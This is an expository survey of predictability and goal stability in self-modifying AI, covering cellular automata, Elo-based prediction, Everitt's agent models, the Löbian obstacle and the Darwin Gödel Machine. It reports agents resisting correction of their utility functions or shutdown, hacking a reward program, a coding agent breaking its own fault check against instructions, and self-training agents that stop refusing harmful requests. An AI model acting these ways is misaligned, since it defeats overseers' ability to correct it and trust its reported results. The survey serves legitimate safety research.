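Even when a program's behaviour is determined, there may be no quick way to work it out. Some processes do have a shortcut. To find where the hour hand of a clock will be in a million hours, divide by 12 and take the remainder, which is 4, so the hand will be four hours ahead of where it is now. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. Finding its state after a million steps requires computing all million steps or doing an equivalent amount of work. If an advanced AI is irreducible, the fastest way to find out what it will do may be to run it, which is little help to someone deciding whether running it is safe.

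In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such processes become predictable when people want less detail. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

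Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the cells into groups of three and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. Three steps of rule 146 then had the same effect on the groups as one step of the much simpler rule 128, under which a black group stays black only if both its neighbours are black. Five neighbouring black groups, or 15 cells, shrink to three groups after three steps of rule 146, to one after six, and to none after nine. Rule 128 predicts this without computing the scattered black cells around the groups, but it can't be used to predict where those cells will be.

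In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They argue that almost every cellular automaton has one at a large enough scale.

The descriptions are not always useful, though. Israeli and Goldenfeld had no proof that rule 146 is irreducible. They could be sure that rule 110 is, because it can carry out any computation, but the predictable description they found for it is trivial. It tracks only whether a block of five cells has the pattern 01010, which never appears after the start. *Prediction* (2010) describes rule 110 as becoming relatively simple and predictable at a coarser grain, which is true only in this limited sense. The same paper gives a better example from physics, an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. Nobody can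 follow the path of one molecule for more than a few collisions, yet an engineer can predict roughly how quickly a heater will warm the room.

These coarse predictions also require the rule to stay the same. Rule 30, one of the 16 for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarser description, turns a black cell white if both its neighbours are black. If rule 30 replaced rule 146, the middle of the run of 15 black cells would turn white in a single step, and the prediction based on rule 128 would fail. A self-modifying AI can change its own rules, so a coarse description of its behaviour is useful only if it remains true after those changes. A stable goal could provide such a description, because it lets someone predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it.

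### Predicting the result of a chess game

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* asks what it means to believe that the former world champion Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player. Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves. He would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position, because he can only look for the move that seems best to him. But if the two played each other, he would expect Kasparov to win.

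The Elo rating system turns this expectation into a number. According to *depth of satisficing* (2015), a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent of the points in their games. The usual formula for the stronger player's expected score E, when the ratings differ by d, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

In 2015 the best chess programs had ratings above 3200. A program rated 3200 has an 800-point advantage over a human master rated 2400, which gives it an expected score of 1/1.01, or about 0.99 points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The master could therefore expect to score about one point in a hundred games. If the master has a 50 per cent chance of guessing each of the program's moves, the chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about 1 in a trillion.

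Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, names this state of knowledge. People considering a sufficiently intelligent program become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the result. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its moves, because a program that made only the moves they expected could not have played much better than they did. A chess master would also find it hard to guess the moves of a program that played at random, but would expect to beat it.

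Knowing the goal lets people predict only the results that matter to the goal. The master can predict a loss, but not whether it will take 25 moves or 60, or which pieces will be left on the board. This hardly matters in chess. But if people ask a powerful AI to eliminate a disease, they may be able to predict that it will succeed, but not what else it will damage or use up. A known supergoal is therefore most reassuring if it covers everything people care about.

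### When the goal is unknown

The prediction that the program will score 0.99 assumes that it is trying to win. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a rewrite has made it try to lose. A program trying to lose can give away its pieces and score almost nothing, so the master's estimate of the program's score falls to about 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5. The master would expect the same score from an opponent of equal strength. The program is as skilled as before, but the master can no longer use that skill to predict who will win.

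More generally, the probability of an outcome O is an average over the goals g that the system might have:

$$P(O) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(O \mid g)$$

If a system is very capable, P(O | g), the probability of outcome O given goal g, will be close to 0 or 1 for any outcome that matters to g and is within the system's power. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about which goal the system has. That uncertainty is small if the system's supergoal is known and stable. If any rewrite might replace the supergoal, the uncertainty grows with each rewrite, and an observer would also need to know which goals might have replaced it.

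When a system has no stable goal, observers therefore struggle to predict both its actions, because it is more capable than they are, and its outcomes, because they don't know what it will be trying to achieve. Yampolskiy's argument alone allows observers to be confident about outcomes, but value drift removes the basis for that confidence. An implied goal would be as useful for predicting outcomes as an explicit one if it were stable and someone could infer it correctly, but an explicit goal that kept changing would soon be of little use.

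Observers may still be able to predict some behaviour from the drives that most goals share. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. Someone who found it could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

### Vinge's wall and two replies

In 1993 Vinge wrote about a future point beyond which people could predict nothing. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found that their most careful extrapolations soon led to the unknowable.

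Yampolskiy also quotes two people who disagreed. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he thought economics would predict some of their behaviour. For more detailed predictions, he suggested listing the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Bostrom thought the world would probably settle into one of these states.

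The prediction about attractors depends on the system keeping its creators' values, which it does not do in Yudkowsky's default case. The world might still settle into an attractor, but that attractor could maximise something no influential person ever wanted. Bostrom's prediction about expansion into space is less affected by changes in the system's values, since resources would be useful for many different goals.

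The physicist Michael Nielsen accepted that predictions might become much less reliable, but thought it ridiculous to claim that none would be useful. He proposed starting with what the laws of physics rule out. Arbital similarly argues that people understand ordinary chemical reactions well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not use them to turn lead into gold.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, applies this approach to a system that tries to get better at predicting the world by rewriting its own program. The system can't draw more accurate conclusions from its data than a perfect application of Bayes' rule would, and it can't compute faster than its hardware allows. It can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data. To keep improving, it will eventually need better hardware or more data. Benthall concludes that a system is unlikely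 to cause an intelligence explosion by rewriting its program alone. If he is right, people who control a system's hardware and data can put some limits on its abilities without knowing its goals. But he does not work out how far above human ability those limits lie, and he gives no upper limit on the improvement that better data could bring.

Predictions of this kind are only as good as people's knowledge of the domain. Arbital contrasts chemistry with human psychology, where newly discovered ways to influence others have often surprised people. It also points out that people in the tenth century could not have contained those of the twentieth, although both were the same species. An AI that knew facts its observers did not might find a strategy they would not recognise in advance as successful.

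Nielsen's method works even if a system's goals keep changing, because the laws of physics apply whatever those goals are. It still leaves a very wide range of possible futures. It can rule out a machine that travels faster than light, but it can't predict whether a slower machine will cure diseases or bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall.

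## Whether a goal can survive self-modification

Yudkowsky's value freeze and Omohundro's drive to protect a goal both depend on the claim that a system that can foresee the effects of a rewrite will refuse one that changes its present goal. If so, a system given a written supergoal at the start should keep it. Researchers have examined this claim in mathematical models of agents that can change their own goals, and in theorems about what an agent can prove about its successors. The claim holds under certain conditions, and writing the goal down does not satisfy all of them.

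### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, showed that under some usual assumptions, agents that can modify their utility functions will not choose to. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats the result for agents that modify themselves only if this strictly increases their expected value. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction and work out what kind of agent the result requires.

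At every step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function that its next version will have. Each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, giving later ones less weight according to a discount factor γ, a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, the next step counts for 90 per cent as much as this one, the step after that for 81 per cent, and the total is at most 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

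Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, but does not realise that a rewrite will change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and it correctly predicts what its rewritten self will do. The realistic agent gives an action a the value

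$$Q_t(a) = E\left[\,u_t + \gamma\, V_t^{\,\text{successor}}\,\right]$$

where u_t is the score for the present step and V is the value of everything afterwards. The successor makes the later decisions, but today's utility function scores them. The hedonistic agent replaces today's utility function with the successor's. The ignorant agent keeps today's function but assumes that its present self will go on making the decisions.

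The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, one command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. To illustrate how each agent would decide, suppose that γ is 0.9 and that an agent that keeps its utility function wins 60 per cent of its games, for a total value of 6. If it issues the command, it will have no reason to prefer one move over another and will win only 10 per cent, for a total value of 1 by its original utility function.

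| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself because its successor will score every position as perfect. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal choice for such an agent. Afterwards, the agent may try only to survive so that it can keep getting high scores, which could make it hard to stop. Or it may become indifferent to everything, including being switched off. They warn that designers could build a hedonistic agent by accident if they have it optimise its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards.

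The ignorant agent has the right goal and does not want to change it. But it sees no difference between the two options, so it may choose the rewrite by accident, much as a robot that does not know where its own computer is might damage it while cleaning.

Only the realistic agent is safe in this sense. If it starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues call this good performance "nearly tautological", because the agent is defined as maximising its original utility function while accounting for the effects of rewriting itself. The result holds for every optimal policy, including one that breaks ties at random. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is true even of an ignorant agent. Designers also don't need to penalise self-modification, so a realistic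 agent can still make harmless rewrites, such as one that speeds up its computation.

These results make Omohundro's claim conditional. A system protects its goal if it is realistic, meaning that it foresees what its rewrites will do and judges them by its current goal. A patchwork of drives has no current utility function to judge rewrites by, so it cannot be realistic unless something else in it serves as that standard. An explicit goal provides the standard, but it does not give the system foresight or stop the designers from building a hedonistic agent, which can read its utility function and uses that ability to replace it.

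### What a realistic agent still gets wrong

A realistic agent protects its original utility function even if its designers made a mistake in it. The agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake for the same reason that it refuses the command in the chess game.

A self-modifying agent may also stop itself from learning what to value. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and expects its owner to teach it next week to prefer coffee. Judged by its current preference, its future self will make worse choices, so it has a reason to turn off its learning. Designers can avoid this by making the learning part of the goal, as Yudkowsky did in his design with an external reference. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar problem with exploration. To learn about the world, an agent must sometimes try actions that look inferior, but a realistic agent may remove this habit because each experiment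 lowers its expected score.

The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to what the agent observes. The chess agent will not replace its goal of earning rewards for winning, but it may stop playing chess and instead hack the program that runs the chessboard so that it receives the reward without winning.

### How small mistakes grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action, which no real system does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when it falls slightly short. They considered an agent whose choices, seen from its starting point, lose at most a small amount ε of the total value it could have obtained. If it can modify itself, the value it loses from step t onwards can be as large as

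$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. If γ is 0.9, the most the agent can obtain is 10, and an ε of 0.01 is a thousandth of that.

| Steps since the start | Largest expected loss from then on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 1.9 |
| 66 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, it acts perfectly for 66 steps, choosing a new version of itself each time, and then turns into a version that never does anything useful again. Valued from the start, everything after step 66 is worth only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or a little under 0.01, so the first version can approve the whole sequence and stay within its permitted error. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99 and an error that is again a thousandth of the total, the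 collapse can come after about 690 steps.

Tětek and colleagues also looked at agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that makes them too impatient. These agents lose value too, but the limit on their losses does not rise with time. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, the loss is never more than 0.2 out of 10. For beliefs that are wrong by at most 0.01 in probability at each step, the limit is about 1.65. Self-modification raises neither limit, because a perfect optimiser never chooses a successor that it considers inferior, and its successors apply the same almost correct standard to their own successors. An agent that chooses carelessly can pick a successor that is worse even by the agent's own standard, and that successor may choose still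 more carelessly.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will do so badly. Their agent can make any change to itself at any time, and nobody corrects it. The deterioration also matters only to people who value the distant future more than the agent does. Designers might well do so, because they may have added the discount factor only to make planning manageable. They could avoid the collapse by making sure that each new version is within 0.01 of the best when it takes over, but the first version has little reason to insist on this, since it hardly values what happens that far ahead.

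Over a long series of rewrites, a system that perfectly optimises a fairly accurate goal is safer than one that has an exactly right goal but makes small mistakes in choosing its successors. This does not hold if the goal is badly wrong, because a perfect optimiser would preserve that goal too.

### Losing the ability to learn

A system may keep its goal and choose sensible rewrites, yet lose the ability to learn from correction. A rewrite can raise an agent's utility on its current evidence while making it harder for the agent to draw reliable conclusions from future evidence. Charles Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this conflict the "utility-learning tension" in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

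Their example is an agent that learns to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by fitting a curve. It uses polynomials, which are sums of powers of x, and the highest power is the degree. A rewrite that raises the degree lets the curve bend more often, so it can fit the known examples better. With a degree of 2, the curve can cross from one class to the other at most twice. With a degree of 19, it can fit any labels on 20 examples, even labels chosen by coin toss. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the agent will classify a twenty-first example correctly. If each increase raises the agent's score and nothing limits the degree, the agent can approve one sensible-looking rewrite after another until it can no longer learn anything from its 20 examples about new ones.

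The general measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent remains guaranteed to be able to learn, whatever the source of its data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the combined flexibility of all the rules its rewrites could ever lead it to use. Checking each version separately is not enough, because a collection of simple families can be very flexible as a whole. Under their proposed "Two-Gate" test, a rewrite must improve the agent's results on separate validation data by at least a set margin and keep the agent's flexibility under a cap that depends on how much data it has.

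*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to AI safety. Methods for keeping models safe, such as training on human feedback and written constitutions, are signals the model has to learn from. If rewrites make a model so flexible that it can fit every correction without generalising from it, it will behave well in the cases people have corrected and unpredictably in others. The paper's conference version, *Position*, calls this "structural incorrigibility" and argues that developers should aim for systems that people can continue to teach, whereas current methods aim for good behaviour in the present.

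The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible source of data, and a system can lose such a guarantee and still be able to learn. Large neural networks, for example, can often memorise random labels and yet generalise well from real ones. The result therefore shows that a system cannot treat its own rising score as evidence that it remains teachable, but not that self-improving systems will become unteachable. This matters most for the third position, in which learning keeps a system's changing goals sensible, and for Yudkowsky's early design, in which an AI had to keep learning from its programmers.

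### The Gödel machine

Some researchers hoped to remove the mistakes by allowing an agent to make only those rewrites it can prove are improvements. One example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s. Everitt and colleagues describe it as able to rewrite any part of its source code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will benefit its future expected utility.

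The machine runs two processes side by side. One deals with the world, and the other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its utility function and what its designers know about the environment. The machine makes a rewrite when the search finds a proof that making it now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. For example, if the machine's current expected utility is 100, a rewrite worth 105 would be an improvement, but the machine will wait if holding out for a better rewrite has an expected utility of 110. Because the utility function is in the axioms, the machine uses its explicit goal to judge every change, including changes to the proof search.

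If the utility function in a Gödel machine's axioms is wrong, the machine will accept rewrites that it has proved serve the wrong goal. It must also reject a useful rewrite if it finds no proof that the rewrite is useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system from 2025, tests its rewrites on benchmarks instead of requiring proof.

The problem is harder when the rewritten machine will go on to rewrite itself. To show that a successor is an improvement, the original machine has to show that the successor's later changes will also be good. The successor will base those changes on its own proofs, so the original machine has to trust proofs it has not seen.

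### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents". They called a design "tiling" if an agent with that design would approve a successor with the same design, so that the design repeats like tiles in a pattern.

Let T be the agent's proof system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The agent has a goal G, and takes an action b only if it has proved in T that b leads to G. It is considering whether to build a successor that uses T and follows the same rule. If the successor could take only three actions, the agent could check each of them. But it cannot list the actions of a smarter successor in advance, so it has to argue in general terms:

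1. The successor will do b only if T proves that b leads to G.
2. If T proves that b leads to G, then b does lead to G.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will lead to G.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second looks obvious, since the agent relies on T for everything else. But the agent has to prove the second step in T, and it cannot. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The second step has the form □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns exactly such statements:

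$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

If T could prove the second step for every statement φ, it could prove that its own proofs are all reliable. But it would then prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2, so its proofs would be useless.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent proof system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If T proves □φ → φ, then adding the negation of φ to T as an axiom gives a larger system that can prove that T does not prove φ. The larger system can also prove that if T does not prove φ, adding the negation of φ to T causes no contradiction. It can therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Adding the negation of φ to T produces an inconsistent system only if T already proves φ, so T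 proves φ.

Löb's theorem lets the agent take the second step only for actions that it can already prove will lead to G. The agent can therefore trust its successor only where it could have worked out the answer itself, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

### A chain that runs out

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust the proofs of a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ assumes that whatever T₄ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₃, and so on down to the sixth agent, which uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor by this method.

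Trust therefore weakens with each generation. For Yudkowsky's billion rewrites, the first agent would have to start at level one billion. The designers wouldn't have to write out each level, because a short rule can generate them all. They could also add a level above all the finite ones, which would let the agent choose later how many generations to allow, but any number it chose would be finite. Most facts about engineering need nothing stronger than T₀, so the later agents might be just as good at their work. But they lose the ability to justify further successors, which a self-improving system needs at every step. Each rewrite also weakens the system's mathematics, though it is supposed to improve everything else.

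Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed the attempts at a solution in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). Removing the obstacle carelessly can cause what researchers call the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button at some point, but it does not matter when. If the agent fully trusts its successor, it can reason that the successor will act only if the goal is assured, so the button will get pressed and the agent does not need to press it now. Each successor reasons the same way about the next, so no agent ever presses the button. Part of the obstacle is therefore protective, because it blocks a kind of self-trust that would be a mistake.

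The obstacle arises when a system has to approve its own replacement using only its own standards of proof, without an outside check. People who build ordinary software don't face it, because they can trust a proof checker without needing the checker itself to produce a proof that it is reliable.

### Trust without proof

A natural reply is that real agents don't need certainty. People trust their future selves without proof, and an AI might do the same if it were, say, 99.99 per cent confident in a successor's reasoning. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that an agent reasoning this way would approve its successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to show this in *Understanding Trust*. They say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version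 when it has the chance.

An agent can fail this test even if its goal never changes. Suppose a being that predicts the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs $10, so an agent that decides afresh at each moment will refuse. If that agent knows about the game in advance, it will want to rewrite itself into one that pays. The rewrite changes how it makes decisions, but its goal is still to get money.

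Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have committed to before learning which situation it was in. Such an agent pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself. They show that if the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, and its rewards depend only on how it behaves, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent avoids having to trust anyone only by making every decision in advance, which no real agent can do.

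In the more realistic version, the agent makes each choice separately, which creates a new problem. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button twice, and makes it forget its first choice before the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it presses red even though two greens would be better. An agent that falls into such traps has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues assume that these traps do not occur, and prove that the agent then does not prefer any self-modification. The agent must know that its later choices will follow its decision rule, but not what those choices will be.

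The result depends on strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response in only one situation and cannot cause further self-modifications. That excludes recursive self-improvement, the case in which goal stability matters most. The agent must also know how valuable its later choices will be before it knows what they are, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results sketches and expect that even the best theorems will have to limit self-modification somehow. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because the change never stops having consequences.

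*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the assumption about the value of later choices. If the agent's estimate of that value is wrong by some amount, the agent might prefer a self-modification, but only by that amount. At least within a single decision, the error does not multiply as errors do in Tětek's model. The agent still has to learn enough for the error to shrink towards zero for every modification it might consider, and the notes do not show that it will.

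A real agent would also need a way to be uncertain about mathematics, since it cannot work out every consequence of what it knows. The leading proposal is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as it computes more. The probabilities need not be perfectly consistent, but no simple and quickly computable strategy can keep winning money by betting against them. A logical inductor can also assign reasonable probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which an agent needs to do to trust itself.

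Demski and colleagues describe two problems with using a logical inductor in an updateless agent. The inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has had little time to compute. An updateless agent that acts on its earliest beliefs would therefore keep commitments based on nearly arbitrary beliefs. The inductor also has probabilities for only finitely many statements at any given time, and a statement describing its whole belief state would be too long to be one of them. It therefore cannot easily work out what it would do in each belief state it might reach. They suggest fixes for both problems and conjecture that these will lead to a better theorem, but they have not proved one.

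Some researchers doubt that the whole problem needs solving. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, thinks the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that improves every part of itself up to superintelligence. The commenter would prefer to study systems with a "fixed meta level", in which the basic learning process never changes but what it learns can become very powerful. Such a system never has to approve a replacement for its standards of judgement. Lenat similarly prevented Eurisko from changing its core, and in both cases a capable enough system may find a way round the restriction.

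### When a goal loses its meaning

All these results assume that the goal continues to mean something. Once the diamond maximiser learns that carbon atoms have smaller parts, it is no longer clear that its goal does. An agent's new model of the world may lack the things its goal refers to, a problem that the researcher Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis in 2011.

He suggested comparing how states in the old and new models respond to the agent's actions, then transferring each old state's utility to the new states that behave most like it. For example, a medical AI might have a simple model in which a patient is either alive, with a utility of 1, or dead, with a utility of 0, and neither treatment nor waiting changes the patient's state. The AI then learns that some patients whose hearts have stopped can be revived. Of these patients, 60 per cent live if it treats them, and all die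 if it waits.

When treated, such a patient behaves like a mixture of 60 per cent alive and 40 per cent dead, which suggests a utility of 0.6. When left waiting, the patient behaves exactly like a dead one, which suggests a utility of 0. Any figure between the two is a reasonable translation, and the choice depends on how much weight the AI gives each comparison. That choice could determine whether the AI sends its only ambulance to this patient or to someone with a broken leg. The original goal gives no basis for choosing a figure, because whoever wrote it did not know there was a third kind of patient.

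A realistic agent rejects a change of goal because it foresees that the change would score badly by its present utility function. This foresight doesn't help with states the function doesn't cover, because they have no score. The agent must extend the function to cover them, and two copies that extended it differently could each claim to have kept the original goal.

Everitt's theorem avoids the problem because its utility functions score histories of actions and observations, and a record of observations stays the same whatever theory the agent adopts to explain it. But people usually care about patients more than about sensor readings, and an agent whose goal concerns only its readings has a reason to tamper with its sensors. Hibbard proposed to prevent such self-deception by having the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. The goal can then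 concern the patients themselves, but the designers can't name things in a model the agent has yet to learn. They have to write specifications, which the agent matches to structures it finds in the model. Whenever the agent adopts a new model, it has to match the specifications again, and the goal may change as a result.

An explicit goal therefore does not guarantee goal stability. A system could keep the text of its supergoal unchanged through many rewrites and still come to pursue something else, because it chose a successor carelessly or began to interpret a word differently. The text does help people notice such a change, because they can compare what the system does with what its goal was supposed to mean, which they cannot do with a system that has only a patchwork of drives.

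## What self-improving systems have done so far

The theorems about goal stability describe agents that can change any part of themselves. Nobody has built such an agent, but researchers have built many programs that can change some parts of themselves and have recorded how those programs behaved.

When a self-improving program behaves unexpectedly, its goal may have changed, or it may have become worse at pursuing the same goal. Suppose a cleaning robot updates its own software and then starts throwing away unopened letters. Its goal may still be to tidy the room, with the robot now worse at recognising rubbish, or its goal may now be to empty the house. The number of discarded letters doesn't show which has happened. It helps to know which part of the robot changed, and whether undoing the change brings back the old behaviour.

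### An agent that edits its own code

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It started with a single coding agent, a language model inside a small program, called a scaffold, that let it run commands and edit files. The agent could rewrite its scaffold but not the language model.

The system keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced. At each step it picks one, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants, though any agent can be picked. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the resulting agent still runs and can still edit code, the system tests it on the benchmark and adds it to the archive.

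After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Most of the changes were sensible engineering. For example, the agents learned to replace a single passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

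Zhang and colleagues also tested both scaffolds with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent, so the gains were not specific to one model. Later models have saturated SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), so the difference between the two scaffolds matters more than their absolute scores.

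In one control run, the original agent did all the editing, even after its descendants had improved. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is the study's best evidence of recursion, because it suggests the improved agents were also better at making improvements. In another control, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system could recover from such changes. Its best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

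Part of the apparent progress came from how the system measured it. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent, a gain of 24 points, but on the full benchmark the gain was 16.5 points. A self-improving system relying on its own test scores would therefore have overestimated its progress by almost half. The gap arises because choosing the best of many agents on a small test favours agents that were lucky or happened to suit those tasks.

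The Darwin Gödel Machine can't show whether values drift, because no rewrite could change the standard used to judge later rewrites. The benchmark, the archive and the rule for choosing parents were all outside the code that the agents could edit, much like the core that Lenat sealed off in Eurisko. Zhang and colleagues did not let agents edit the selection process or retrain their own language model, leaving both to future work.

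### A perfect score without the intended result

The system also produced an unexpected result when the standard was fixed. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to correct a fault in which the language model wrote a fictitious record of using a tool instead of using it. They scored each agent on three tasks with an automatic check for the fault. One line of agents reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications without removing the fault. The second modification had changed the agent's records so that the check no longer worked, although the instructions had told the agent not to change that part of the records. Another line made real progress on the fault and scored 1.67.

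This action was unexpected, but nothing suggests that a goal had changed. The new code looks much like routine tidying of the record format. The agent may have been gaming the check or may have broken it by accident, and the search would have rewarded it either way. Eurisko similarly rewarded a rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of failure happened more often when they left it visible. The archive preserved every change, so they could find the cause by reading two modifications, which is far easier than reading a billion.

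### Later systems

Most successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine also keep the standard of success fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This addresses a weakness in the earlier design, because an agent that is good at fixing bugs may be poor at producing better agents. Live-SWE-Agent, another system in the survey, changes its scaffold while working on a task, mostly by making itself new tools.

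*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares several recent designs, including one of its own called Recuris.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | The language model and the selection process |
| AlphaEvolve | The program it is trying to improve | Its own search procedure |
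| Memento | A bank of past cases | The language model |
| Recuris | The control of its memory | The language model and the improvement procedure |

The designs it reviews accept a change either because the model judges it useful or because a single overall score goes up. Neither test would detect a change that raised the score while weakening something the score did not measure, such as caution.

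A few systems, including Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). That brings them closer to the situation in the drift argument. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised improvement procedure may have different preferences or looser criteria for accepting changes. But a system can change how it searches for improvements without changing what counts as one, just as a chess player can study differently and still want to win. None of these systems freely rewrites whatever sets its goals.

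### Safety lost while agents improve

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested for side effects instead of gains in agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow. It calls self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful results "misevolution."

Shao and colleagues tested models from published projects in which a system trains itself. Every model they tested was less safe after training on data it had generated, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. In one of the projects, Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues ran this training for 200 steps, tested the model every ten, and found that its safety declined gradually throughout. A computer-use agent that learned from its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously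 avoided.

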